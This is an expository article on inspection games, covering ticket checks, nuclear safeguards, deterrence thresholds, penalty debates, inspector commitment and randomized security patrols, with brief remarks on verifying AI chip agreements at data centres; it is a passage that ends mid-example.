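# Inspection Games: How Random On-Site Visits Deter Violations, from Nuclear Safeguards to AI Compute Sites

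## What an inspection game is

An inspection game is a mathematical model of one party checking whether another follows a rule. The inspector, such as a transport company, a tax office or an international agency, never has the staff or money to check everything. The inspectee, which can be a passenger, a company or a state, would gain something by breaking the rule undetected. Each side plans with the other in mind. The model is meant to work out how the inspector should use its few visits.

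Mathematicians developed inspection games in the early 1960s for nuclear arms control. Researchers have since applied them to tax auditing, fare evasion, environmental pollution and homeland security (von Stengel, *Recursive Inspection Games*, 2016). Some people working on possible international agreements about AI now want to know whether the same mathematics would suit visits to large data centres.

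### Ticket checks in Munich

According to a July 1997 newspaper report, Munich's city treasurer complained that the ticket inspectors on the city's public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses this complaint to show how the theory works. The right number of inspectors is not obvious. A single inspector would collect plenty of fines, but only because many passengers would travel without paying, which the transport company does not want. If there were enough inspectors to check everybody, all passengers would pay, and the large, expensive staff would collect no fines.

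Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine is €60, and each check costs the company €1.50. A passenger who travels without a ticket and meets no inspector saves €3, the gain g. A passenger who is caught pays the €60 fine instead of the €3 fare, so the loss b compared with complying is €57.

Neither side can settle on a fixed habit. If the company checks everyone, all passengers pay, and the company would then save money by not checking. If it checks no one, passengers stop paying, and checks become worthwhile again. Both sides therefore need a mixed strategy, which is a plan to choose among actions at random with set probabilities, such as "check each passenger with a probability of one in twenty". An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player would gain by changing only their own.

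In the equilibrium of the ticket game, the company checks each passenger with probability p = 3/60, or 5%. A fare dodger then pays an average of 5% of €60, or €3, which is the price of a ticket. Passengers dodge the fare 2.5% of the time, because at that rate the average check brings in €1.50 in fines, which equals the cost of the check.

Oddly, the equilibrium rate of checking depends only on the passenger's stakes, which are the fare and the fine. If checks became twice as expensive, the rate of checking would stay at 5% and fare dodging would double, because the rate of dodging depends only on the cost of a check and the fine. Equilibria in mixed strategies usually work like this, since each player's probabilities have to leave the other player with nothing to gain by switching.

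Avenhaus found that the real rate of checks on Munich's trains was close to the fare divided by the fine, as the formula requires. In equilibrium the fines should also have covered the cost of the inspectors, but they did not. Part of his explanation is that the checks were not truly random. The formula assumes that nobody sees a check coming, but habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the inspectors reached them. The inspectors also took too little account of how much passengers differ in how often and at what hours they travel.

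### Nuclear safeguards

The best-developed inspection games concern nuclear material. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons commit not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. These checks are meant to expose a violation called diversion, in which a state takes uranium or plutonium out of a civilian plant and uses it for a weapon. Here the IAEA is the inspector and the state is the inspectee.

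Inspection visits are scarce. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, or a little over two per place. The figure for 2025 was nearly 3,000, across 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, and more than 24,000 seals that inspectors verified during the year, help cover the time between visits.

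A limited budget is only one reason the IAEA has to ration its visits. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model text from which the agency negotiates its agreement with each state, requires it to keep the number, length and timing of routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. A facility with very little nuclear material gets at most one routine inspection a year. The states that accepted safeguards wanted protection from disruption and from the loss of commercial secrets. The same text also permits the IAEA to make some of its routine inspections without advance notice, on the principle of random sampling, which gives the mixed strategies of game theory a legal basis.

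Paragraph 28 sets out the legal aim of safeguards, which is the "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material and the deterrence of such diversion "by the risk of early detection". The aim of deterrence makes safeguards an inspection game. A visit can serve this purpose without finding anything, if the prospect of it led the state to leave the material where it was.

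The two halves also correspond to two families of models. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) connect "early" with models in which the inspector tries to keep the detection time, from the start of a violation to its discovery, short. They connect "timely" with models in which the inspector must find a violation within a critical time for the discovery to be of any use. For nuclear material, the critical time is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

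Some people object to this emphasis on catching cheats. In an explanation of safeguards, the IAEA described itself as an international auditor whose findings reduce distrust among states, and added that deterrence matters in very few real cases, if any. Another IAEA text recorded a complaint that "timely detection" and "deterrence" had come to overshadow the promise that each state makes in the first paragraph of its agreement. Avenhaus reports that officials and political scientists have often criticised analysts for assuming that a state might violate a treaty it has ratified.

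He answers that the assumption is unavoidable. To show that compliance is an equilibrium, one has to treat violation as a real option and calculate what the state would get from it. This seems logically right to me, but it doesn't answer the officials' practical point.

Visits to a state that does not want a bomb provide only reassurance, since there is nothing to deter. But an inspector cannot reliably tell such a state from one that is hiding its intentions, so it has to plan its visits as if the inspectee might be tempted to cheat.

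### Why inspection is not quality control

Avenhaus and Krieger call a situation an inspection game only if the inspector faces an adversary who acts strategically. A factory that tests one light bulb in every hundred is not in an inspection game, although it too checks a sample because it cannot check everything. The bulbs fail for reasons unrelated to the testing schedule, so the factory can test every Tuesday morning and learn as much as it would at any other time. If an inspector came only on Tuesday mornings, the inspectee would soon start breaking the rule on Wednesdays.

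The inspectee can choose when to violate, and it can also interfere with the evidence. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, pointed out that someone may have tampered with the population before the inspector samples it, to make detection less likely. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, say that this possibility of manipulating the data turns an ordinary statistical test into a game.

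The difference matters when setting a visit rate from past records. In quality control, last year's defect rate is a fair guide to how much testing is needed this year, but in an inspection game, last year's violations were partly a response to last year's visits. A clean record may mean that the inspectee never wanted to cheat or that the visits deterred it. In the second case, cutting the visits would lead to violations.

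A submarine trying to escape a destroyer acts strategically, but it breaks no agreed rule by hiding. Avenhaus and Krieger class such cases as search problems rather than inspection games.

### What each side wants

A game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains, the other loses. The ticket game would be zero-sum if checks cost nothing, since every euro one side lost would go to the other. Because checks cost money, the game is non-zero-sum, and the players' combined payoff is lower in some outcomes than in others.

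Arms control is non-zero-sum because both sides prefer compliance to a detected violation, and deterrence depends on this shared preference. In Avenhaus's model of a treaty, the inspector does best when the state complies, loses something when it catches a violation, and loses more when it misses one. The state also loses when the inspector catches it.

Zero-sum models are still useful when the inspector assumes a violation will happen and wants only to find it quickly. One player's payoff is then the detection time, and the other's is its negative. Avenhaus and Krieger stress the practical advantage that the best schedule then depends only on technical quantities, such as how likely a visit is to detect a violation. To determine whether visits will deter, the inspector also needs what they call political parameters, meaning the inspectee's gain from an undetected violation and its loss from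 being caught. These parameters depend on things like how much a government wants a bomb, which can't be measured the way an engineer measures how well a seal works.

### Missed violations and false alarms

A visit can go wrong in two ways. The inspector may miss a violation that has taken place, with probability β, or raise a false alarm at a site that has kept to the rule, with probability α. The detection probability, 1 − β, is the chance that a visit made during or after a violation reveals it.

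Which errors can occur depends on how the inspector checks. Suppose a store holds 500 sealed containers, one of them empty, and the inspector opens 50 at random. The inspector may miss the empty container but will not mistake a full one for an empty one, so α is zero and β is not. Both errors are possible when the inspector has to measure material. If a plant's records list 100 kilograms and the inspector measures 99.8, the missing 200 grams may be due to theft or to the ordinary imprecision of the instruments. Tightening the test against one error then makes the other more likely. False alarms waste both sides' time and cause them trouble, which is another reason realistic inspection games are seldom zero-sum.

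### From test bans to wider treaties

*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the history of the field into three phases. The first ran from about 1961 to 1968 and concerned a ban on nuclear tests. Underground explosions and earthquakes both cause tremors, so an inspector allowed only a few on-site visits would have to choose which tremors to investigate. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned early studies of such problems, and Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, modelled an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of events. In 1966 Michael Maschler moved beyond zero-sum games and introduced inspector leadership, in which the inspector announces its visit probabilities first and is bound to them. These studies were strong on game theory but gave less attention to measurement errors.

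That changed after 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the IAEA a huge bookkeeping task. The central method of the second phase was material accountancy, in which inspectors compare the amount of nuclear material a plant should have, according to its records, with the amount physically there. Because no measurement is perfect, the two figures can differ even when no material has been diverted. Researchers therefore had to build statistical decision theory into their games, and α and β became as important as the number of visits.

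The third phase began around 1985 with treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons. Events in Iraq and North Korea also exposed what many saw as failures of nuclear safeguards, and researchers began to study how the technical and political sides of verification are connected. Since the mid-1990s, much of the work has dealt with the timing of interim inspections, the lighter visits between thorough annual checks.

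Inspection games have been studied much more than they have been used. Avenhaus and Krieger, who have spent much of their careers on these models, write that some of the models give concrete advice but that they know of no real application for others. Many papers deal with customs officers who patrol a strait for smugglers, for example, but Avenhaus and Krieger found no case in the open literature of anyone using the results. They add that even in arms control, models of inspection over time have been used much less outside nuclear safeguards than they deserve.

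AI would be a new field for inspection games. An agreement that limited what states or companies may do with large numbers of AI chips would create the familiar problem of having few inspectors and inspectees who are tempted to cheat. This problem would arise at AI compute sites (data centres with enough AI chips to matter under the agreement), and above all at declared sites, which the inspectee has reported and opened to inspection. Visiting inspectors would compare the chips in the building with the declaration, check any seals or monitoring equipment, and examine records of what the chips had been running.

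## How often to visit and how hard to punish: the single-visit model

The simplest inspection game has one inspectee, one rule and at most one visit. The inspectee complies or violates, the inspector visits or stays away, and neither knows the other's choice when making its own. The Munich ticket game had this form, but in that game a check always exposed a fare dodger. An inspector at a nuclear plant or a data centre can miss a violation, so the model includes β, the probability that a visit fails to detect one.

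### The four outcomes

Let the inspectee's payoff from complying be zero, whether or not the inspector visits. This ignores the trouble a false alarm would cause a compliant site. If the inspectee violates and the inspector doesn't visit, it gains g. If it violates and the inspector visits, it loses b with probability 1 − β and still gains g with probability β, so its expected payoff is βg − (1 − β)b.

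A visit costs the inspector c, an undetected violation does harm h, and catching a violation has value s, for instance because the inspector can then stop it before the worst of the harm is done.

| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits** | inspectee: 0; inspector: −c | inspectee: βg − (1 − β)b; inspector: −h + (1 − β)s − c |
| **Inspector stays away** | inspectee: 0; inspector: 0 | inspectee: g; inspector: −h |

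### The deterrence threshold

Suppose the inspectee knows the visit probability p but not whether a visit will actually come. A violation comes to light only if the inspector visits and also finds it, so the overall chance of being caught is p(1 − β). The violator loses b with that probability and otherwise gains g, for an expected payoff of g − p(1 − β)(g + b). Violating stops paying when this falls to zero or below, which gives the condition for deterrence:

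p(1 − β) ≥ g/(g + b)

The right-hand side, the deterrence threshold, is the gain from a violation relative to the whole difference between getting away with it and being caught. At the threshold, the inspectee is indifferent between violating and complying, so a cautious inspector would aim a little above it.

Suppose visits miss one violation in five (β = 0.2). If the penalty equals the gain, the threshold is 50%, and the inspector has to visit with a probability of 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. If the penalty is nine times the gain, the threshold drops to 10% and the visit probability to 12.5%. The table gives more cases, including some where visits miss half of all violations.

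| Penalty b | Deterrence threshold | Visit probability needed, β = 0.2 | Visit probability needed, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1g | 90.9% | no rate is enough | no rate is enough |
| 0.25g | 80% | 100% | no rate is enough |
| 0.5g | 66.7% | 83.3% | no rate is enough |
| g | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 2g | 33.3% | 41.7% | 66.7% |
| 4g | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| 9g | 10% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 19g | 5% | 6.25% | 10% |
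| 99g | 1% | 1.25% | 2% |

The Munich fare dodger, who risks €57 to save €3, belongs in the row for 19g.

Near the top of the table, visits can't make up for a weak penalty. Even if the inspector comes every time, a violator escapes with probability β, so violating is still worthwhile unless (1 − β)b is at least βg. The minimum penalty is therefore gβ/(1 − β), a condition that Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013) include in their general version of the game in *Inspection and crime prevention*. With β = 0.2, the minimum is a quarter of the gain. With β = 0.5 it equals the gain, and with β = 0.9 it is nine times the gain. Avenhaus expresses the same condition as a limit on β, which must stay below 1/(1 + g/b) even if the inspector always visits.

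Doubling the penalty cuts the required visits by a larger percentage when the penalty is already large, though there are then fewer visits to cut. With β = 0.2, doubling the penalty from half the gain to the full gain cuts the required visits by a quarter. Doubling it from twice the gain to four times cuts them by 40%, and for very large penalties each doubling nearly halves them. At any given penalty, deterrence depends on p and β only through the product p(1 − β), so a higher detection probability per visit also reduces the number of visits needed. Raising that probability from 50% to 80% cuts the required visits by three-eighths.

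All of these figures depend on a guess about g. An inspector who believes the penalty is nine times the gain will visit with a probability of 12.5%. If the gain is three times as large as the inspector thinks, the penalty is only three times the gain, the threshold is 25%, and the right visit probability is a little over 31%. But the chance of being caught is still 10%, so the inspectee can expect to gain by violating.

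### When both sides choose at once

So far the inspector has committed to a known visit probability and the inspectee has responded to it. If both instead choose at the same time, each responding to what it expects of the other, no pair of fixed choices is stable. As in the ticket game, if the inspector always visits, the inspectee complies. The visits then waste money, so the inspector stops them, and the inspectee goes back to violating.

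This circle depends on two conditions. The penalty must exceed the minimum, or the inspectee would violate even if it expected a visit. A visit to a known violator must also be worth its cost, so (1 − β)s must be greater than c. Otherwise the inspector never visits and the inspectee always violates, whatever the penalty. In Avenhaus's basic treaty model, which leaves out false alarms and the cost of visiting, an inspector loses nothing by visiting a compliant state, so the state complies in equilibrium as long as β is low enough.

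With costly visits, the equilibrium is again in mixed strategies. The inspectee is willing to mix only if violating and complying pay equally well, so the inspector visits with probability

p = g/[(1 − β)(g + b)]

This is just the deterrence condition with an equals sign. The inspector, in turn, is willing to mix only if a visit is worth exactly what it costs on average. If the inspectee violates with probability q, a visit catches a violation with probability q(1 − β), and the two sides balance when q(1 − β)s = c. The inspectee therefore violates with probability

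q = c/[(1 − β)s]

Violations continue even when the inspector visits at the deterrence threshold, because if they stopped altogether, the inspector would have no reason to pay for visits and would cut them.

The second formula does not contain the penalty b, so raising the penalty above the minimum does not change q, the probability that a site violates. Suppose a visit costs 1 unit and catching a violation is worth 25. With β = 0.2, q is 1/(0.8 × 25), or 5%. Among a hundred identical sites, five violate on average, whether the penalty is one times the gain or nine times. Raising the penalty from the lower level to the higher cuts the inspector's visits from 62.5 to 12.5 and the violations it catches from 2.5 to 0.5. The inspector saves 50 units on visits but loses two catches worth 25 units each, so it is no better off, and undetected violations rise from 2.5 to 4.5.

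In this model, violations would fall if visits cost less or if each catch were worth more to the inspector. A higher detection probability reduces both violations and visits.

A violation probability of 5% is harder to interpret for a single state than for a crowd of passengers, because a government doesn't decide at random whether to build a bomb. Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, point out that a player in such an equilibrium has no positive reason to randomize, because each of its options has the same expected payoff. They favour an interpretation that the economist John Harsanyi proposed in 1973. Each player has a slight leaning that the other can't see, such as a taxpayer's hunch about whether the authorities will really collect a fine. Each then makes a definite choice, and the probabilities describe what the other side can expect.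 On this interpretation, 5% is the chance that the inspector is facing an inspectee whose leaning leads it to violate.

### Do heavier penalties reduce violations?

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that the best way to enforce the law was to combine the highest possible penalties with the lowest possible probability of catching offenders. In the table of penalties, this means choosing a row as far down as possible, where deterrence takes the fewest visits.

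The political scientist Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, called this kind of reasoning the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. The chance of rain does not depend on whether someone takes an umbrella, but police make decisions too, and may patrol less if fewer drivers speed. As Spengler summarises the objection, Becker's recommendation works only if the probability of detection is fixed from outside the game.

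As Chiarini and Marzano explain, a higher penalty reduces offences at first, but the police respond by cutting back on enforcement. This makes offending attractive again, and in the new equilibrium the rate of offending is the same as before. Tsebelis applied the argument to regulation, international economic sanctions and organisation theory. In a longer treatment, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990), he presented the game as an improvement on the conventional economic account of crime. In a later working paper on doping in sport, Kirstein similarly concluded that more punishment does not make athletes more likely to comply when the enforcer's decisions are imperfect, and that nothing deters doping completely.

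The algebra is correct, so most of the replies criticized the assumptions. In *Crime and Punishment* (1990), a published exchange with Tsebelis, William Bianco objected that the police and the public meet repeatedly, so the model should be a repeated game. Peter Ordeshook wanted more than two players and also alleged technical errors. Tsebelis defended his analysis. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) has since given Bianco's point some support. In its model, one inspector who plans ahead faces a population of offenders who don't. That inspector does as well as one who could commit to a probability of inspection, presumably because it has a reason to keep visiting even when a particular visit isn't worthwhile on its own.

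Another reply is that a higher penalty can reduce violations when the inspector collects it. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) concluded that Tsebelis's result holds in some games and fails in others, depending on how the players are linked. Chiarini and Marzano object that the two sides' payoffs are seldom independent. In their tax example, an evader who is caught pays the tax T plus a fine of d times T, and the revenue agency collects both. The agency audits with probability 1/(1 + d), and the taxpayer evades with probability c/[(1 + d)T], so a higher fine reduces both. The ticket game works the same way: a fine of €120 instead of €60 would halve the rate of checks to 2.5% and the rate of fare dodging to 1.25%. Kolokoltsov and colleagues also let the inspector keep the fine, and violations in their equilibrium fall as the fine rises. Von Stengel's formulas give the same result for zero-sum games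 in general, because whatever the inspectee pays goes to the inspector.

Whether s rises with b depends on the penalty. Trade sanctions that leave a weapons programme running raise only b. Dismantling the plant, or confiscating the chips in a data centre, also raises s, because it ends the violation and so makes a catch more valuable to the inspector. Tsebelis's assumption that s does not rise with b looks reasonable for arms control in that a treaty inspector collects no fines, but it leaves out this second kind of penalty. Such a penalty should reduce violations even in Tsebelis's own game, provided somebody imposes it.

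Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, changed the order of play and the range of choices. If the police announce a policy first and stick to it, penalties do affect crime, since the police no longer relax when crime falls. This is called inspector leadership, and it is the most direct way to avoid the odd result. They also argued that the result depends on choices being all-or-nothing. In practice, a driver can choose any speed, and a site operator can break a limit by a little or a lot. When both sides choose from a continuous range, penalties matter even if they choose at the same time. When choices are all-or-nothing, small changes in the penalty don't affect violations, but large ones do. They compared this to a shopper who can buy either fifty apples or none, and who may still buy none after the price drops.

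In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) answered with two new models, one in which neither side fully knows the other's payoffs and one with several levels of violation. In both, penalties still changed only the behaviour of the police.

Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, tried to settle this part of the dispute with a model in which a firm can spend various amounts on compliance and the fine depends on how far it falls short. The agency does not receive the fines and cannot commit itself in advance. In an invented example, full compliance costs the firm €10 million, partial compliance costs €6 million, and the fine for doing nothing is €20 million. An inspection costs the agency 1 unit. Catching partial compliance is worth 2 units to the agency, and catching a firm that does nothing is worth more.

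- With a fine of €2 million for partial compliance, the firm complies partially even though it is certain to face an inspection, because €8 million is less than €10 million. A fine of €3 million changes nothing.
- At €5 million, partial compliance no longer pays under certain inspection. The firm now complies fully half of the time, and the agency inspects with a probability of 80%.
- At €6 million the firm still complies fully half of the time, and the probability of inspection drops to 67%.

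Raising the penalty from €3 million to €5 million reduces violations, as Hirshleifer and Rasmusen would expect. Adding another million only reduces inspections, as Tsebelis would expect. In Franckx's general results, too, the fines determine which levels of compliance the firm mixes between, but not how often it chooses each one. Even within one model, then, whether a higher penalty reduces violations depends on whether the increase is large enough to remove one of the inspectee's options.

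In a model where the inspector moves first, *Rewarding policemen increases crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) found that stronger incentives to enforce the law led to more infractions. The single-visit game offers one way this could happen. An inspector who announces a visit rate at the threshold gets compliance and pays for the visits. Announcing a rate just below the threshold leads to a violation every time, and the inspector catches some of these violations. The inspector prefers the lower rate if the expected value of catches, s × g/(g + b), is greater than the harm, h. When the penalty equals the gain, a catch would have to be worth more than twice the harm of the violation. That can't happen if a catch is valuable only for the harm it prevents, but it can if the inspector earns a large enough bonus for each catch.

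## Committing in advance to published odds

In the single-visit game, the inspectee sometimes violates because the inspector would stop visiting if it never did. That changes if the inspector can commit to a visit probability before the inspectee chooses. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, lets only the inspector commit, because the inspectee has already promised to comply and so can't announce that it will sometimes violate.

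The inspectee would also profit from leading. With the last section's figures, a visit is worth its cost only if the inspectee violates at least 5% of the time. If the inspectee could credibly announce a rate of 4.9%, the inspector would never visit.

In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one player commits first and the other replies. Von Stengel, following Maschler, pictures the inspector's commitment as a "roulette wheel". The inspector sets the odds on the wheel, tells the inspectee what they are, and visits whenever the wheel lands on a visit. The inspectee knows the odds but has to choose before seeing the result.

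The inspector has to keep the result of each random draw hidden until the site operator has acted. Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that committing to a probability is different from picking an action at random and then announcing it. If the operator learned each morning whether inspectors were coming, it would violate on the days they weren't, whatever the published odds.

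An inspector can also publish its whole test procedure in advance, including which measurements will raise an alarm. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) model this in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* and write that various international safeguards systems already work on this principle.

### An example with numbers

Suppose the inspectee gains 10 from an undetected violation and loses 90 if caught, and visits miss one violation in five. A visit costs the inspector 1 unit. A violation does 40 units of harm, and catching it recovers 25 of them. The average payoffs are then:

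| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits** | inspectee: 0; inspector: −1 | inspectee: −70; inspector: −21 |
| **Inspector stays away** | inspectee: 0; inspector: 0 | inspectee: 10; inspector: −40 |

If both sides choose at the same time, the probability of a visit is 12.5% and the probability of a violation is 5%, as in the last section. The gains from catching violations exactly offset the expense of the visits, so the inspector's average loss is 5% of 40, or 2 units per site.

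Now let the inspector announce its visit probability first.

| Announced visit probability | Inspectee's payoff from violating | Inspectee's reply | Inspector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | violates | −40 |
| 12% | 0.4 | violates | −37.72 |
| 12.5% | 0 | complies | −0.125 |
| 13% | −0.4 | complies | −0.13 |
| 20% | −6 | complies | −0.2 |

The inspector does best by announcing a 12.5% chance of inspection, the same probability as in the simultaneous game, but the inspectee now complies every time. Over a hundred sites, the inspector makes the same 12 or 13 visits, the five violations disappear, and the inspector's loss falls from 200 units to 12.5. The inspectee is no worse off, since its average payoff was also zero in the simultaneous game.

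Von Stengel proves this for every two-by-two game with the same circle of incentives, provided the inspector prefers compliance to violation at the threshold probability. An inspector that earns a large enough bonus for each catch, like the one at the end of the last section, does not meet this condition. He also extends the result to games with many periods, in which the inspectee complies as long as the inspector has visits left.

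Becker's advice about heavy penalties also works again when the inspector commits in advance, because a higher penalty lets the inspector make fewer visits and still prevent every violation.

*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that leading is never a disadvantage in equilibrium if the leader can commit to a mixed strategy. Conitzer's intuition is that the leader could always announce the probabilities it would have used anyway. The leader gains nothing by announcing them in a zero-sum game, but arms control is not zero-sum.

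### Why an indifferent inspectee complies

At exactly 12.5%, the inspectee gets zero on average whether it complies or violates, so it has no reason to prefer complying. Maschler assumed that an indifferent inspectee picks the option that is better for the inspector. He added that the inspector could get almost the same result without this assumption by announcing a slightly higher probability.

Later authors, beginning with Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir in 1991, turned that remark into a proof. Suppose the inspectee would violate at an inspection probability of 12.5%. The inspector could deter the violation by announcing a slightly higher probability, such as 12.6%, but 12.55% would also work with fewer inspections, and 12.51% with fewer still. There would be no best announcement, and an equilibrium requires one. Therefore, in the only equilibrium, the inspectee complies at the 12.5% threshold.

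I wouldn't want a treaty to rely on this argument, because announcing an inspection probability half a percentage point too low lowers the inspector's payoff by more than 37 units per site, while announcing one half a point too high lowers it by only 0.005.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) show in *Pure or Unstable* that such fragility is normal. If a game's payoffs are random, then with probability one the leader's best commitment is either a definite action or a mixture at which the follower has another reply that is equally good for itself and worse for the leader. They also warn leaders against staying too close to the optimum, because a follower who makes small mistakes or accepts a small sacrifice can still do great damage.

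In the example, an inspector that announces 20% makes only 7.5 more visits per hundred sites than it needs to. With this margin, the inspectee still complies if its gain from violating is 17 instead of the 10 that the inspector estimated.

### Holding the inspector to its odds

Once every site complies, the inspector is again tempted to skip costly visits, and an inspectee that expects this will go back to violating. At an announced inspection probability of 12.5%, violating becomes worthwhile if the inspectee believes that the inspector skips one drawn visit in ten, which would make the real probability 11.25%. At an announced 20%, the inspector could skip more than a third of its drawn visits before violating became worthwhile. Conitzer stresses that the commitment must be absolute and visible to the other side. A bare statement of intent doesn't work, because the other side knows that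 whoever made it will want to back out.

As one remedy, a treaty could give the inspector a fixed budget of working days that it may spend only on visits, so that it saves nothing by skipping them. However, this makes the total public, and an inspectee that counts the visits knows when they have run out. In von Stengel's game over many periods, the inspectee violates from then on. A fixed budget also does not make the inspector choose sites at random, since its staff might prefer those near a good airport.

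Von Stengel suggests in passing that a treaty could fix an overall frequency of visits and use a public randomization device. If both sides watched a lottery drum, for example, anyone could check at once whether the inspector obeyed the draw. But the site operator would learn the result as soon as the inspector did. A public draw is therefore safe only if the operator can't use the warning, for example because inspectors arrive within hours and hiding the violation would take days. If a site isn't drawn, its operator knows that no inspection will come before the next draw, so the time between draws must be shorter than the time it takes to commit a violation and clean up afterwards.

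Standard cryptography offers a way to keep the schedule secret and still prove later that it was random:

1. At the start of a quarter, the inspector picks a long secret number and publishes its hash, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the number without revealing it.
2. The inspectee publishes a random number of its own.
3. An agreed formula combines the two numbers into a visit or no visit for each day of the quarter. Only the inspector can calculate the schedule.
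4. After the quarter, the inspector publishes its secret number. Anyone can then check it against the fingerprint, recalculate the schedule, and compare it with the visits that took place.

Neither side can steer the result, because the inspector fixed its number before seeing the inspectee's, and the inspectee chose without knowing the inspector's. The audit reveals the past schedule but nothing about the next quarter's, as long as the inspector picks a new number. However, the inspector's staff hold a schedule for up to three months ahead, which someone could leak or steal. A new draw every day would reduce that risk. Leaving a sealed schedule with a third party would be simpler, but both sides would have to trust whoever drew it up and whoever kept it.

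An audit of this kind finds a skipped visit only after the inspectee has had the chance to exploit it. The audit works by deterring the inspector, in effect now an inspectee itself, from skipping visits, so skipping must also carry a penalty.

### Security games in use

The main real-world applications of leadership with random schedules are in policing and security. In a security game, a defender commits to a random pattern of patrols, and an attacker studies the pattern before choosing a target. The attacker has signed no agreement, and the defender usually has too few patrols to make every target unattractive. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which an attacker gains 30 at an unguarded target and loses 10 at a guarded one. The defender would have to guard that target 75% of the time to eliminate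 the attacker's expected gain. Since it can't do this everywhere, it gives more protection to the targets that matter most, allowing for the attacker's response.

Jain and colleagues built the program ARMOR, which the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using in August 2007. It makes random schedules for checkpoints on the roads into the airport and for dog patrols in the terminals. The police estimate what an attack on each target would be worth to each side, and the program calculates the best probabilities and draws a schedule from them. A related program, IRIS, began assigning US air marshals to some international flights in October 2009. Bulinski and colleagues list later systems for Coast Guard patrols, wildlife protection and fare inspection on public transport, the same problem as in the Munich example.

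By January 2009, police had inspected 285,589 vehicles at checkpoints scheduled by ARMOR. They found 30 drug offences at checkpoints in 2008, compared with 4 in the 15 months before they began using ARMOR. Jain and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this increase, because the number of checkpoints also varied. Catches are also an awkward measure of deterrence, since successful deterrence would eventually reduce them.

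Without a controlled field trial, Jain and colleagues relied on expert opinion, continued use by the police, and simulations. A proper trial would have alternated the old and new methods for months while everything else stayed constant, and switching methods would itself have changed what attackers saw.

In simulations of the airport's dog patrols, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule did better than six teams assigned to terminals with equal probability, with average defender scores of 1.11 and −1.47. Assigning air marshals with equal probability did 19% worse than the program's schedule in the largest region tested.

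Another simulation modeled the airport's earlier practice, in which officers rotated the checkpoints with some random changes but never used the same one two days running. Simulated attackers who watched for up to 100 days could exploit this pattern, and ARMOR's schedules gave the defender a better average result.

These comparisons support weighting the odds by what is at stake and avoiding patterns. But the simulated attackers reason much as the theory predicts, so the results can't show that real attackers would behave the same way. *Stackelberg Security Games* (2018), a survey by researchers in the field, ranks the deployed systems among the most successful applications of game theory. That seems fair as a description of how widely agencies have adopted them, but there is much less evidence that they prevent attacks.

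### When the other side misjudges the odds

Airport police don't publish their probabilities, so an attacker has to estimate them by watching. An attacker who can't see a commitment shouldn't be influenced by it, so the defender needs probabilities that also work when both sides choose at once. Conitzer reports a 2011 proof by Korzhyk and colleagues that, in security games, the defender's best probabilities to commit to are also equilibrium probabilities in that case. The proof assumes only that a patrol able to guard several targets can also guard any smaller selection of them. The defender can then use the same schedule without knowing how closely attackers are watching.

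The inspector in the example is in a similar position, because 12.5% is the right probability in both versions of the game, but the inspectee behaves differently. If the inspectee can't see the commitment or doesn't believe it, the players are back in the simultaneous game, and the inspectee violates 5% of the time.

An operator needs a long time to learn the odds from experience alone. Suppose an inspector holds a random draw each month that gives a site a 12.5% chance of a visit. Even if the inspector is honest, the site will go a whole year without a visit about one year in five. After three years, there is a 16% chance that the operator has seen two visits or fewer, which would suggest a rate below 6%. To estimate the rate to within 2.5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the operator would need about 670 monthly draws, which would take 56 years.

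## Dividing a limited number of visits over time and over sites

An inspectee can exploit a fixed number of visits by counting them. If the last of the year's four visits takes place in August, for example, the inspectee can violate from September to December at no risk. The inspector therefore has to decide how quickly to use its visits. If it watches several sites, it also has to decide where to make them.

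### Two months and one visit

According to Avenhaus and Krieger, Dresher's 1962 model was the earliest known inspection game over time. The inspector has m visits to use over n periods, at most one per period. The inspectee can violate in one of the periods. It sees every visit, so it always knows how many are left. A visit is certain to reveal the violation if it takes place in the same period, and cannot reveal it otherwise. Dresher assumed that the penalty b equals the gain g.

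The smallest interesting case has two months and one visit. Let p be the probability that the inspector uses its visit in the first month. The inspectee has two options:

- If it violates in the first month, it gains g with probability 1 − p and loses b with probability p. Its average payoff is (1 − p)g − pb.
- If it waits, the inspector uses up its visit in the first month with probability p, and the inspectee then violates safely in the second month. Otherwise the visit is still to come, so the inspectee complies and gets nothing. Its average payoff is pg.

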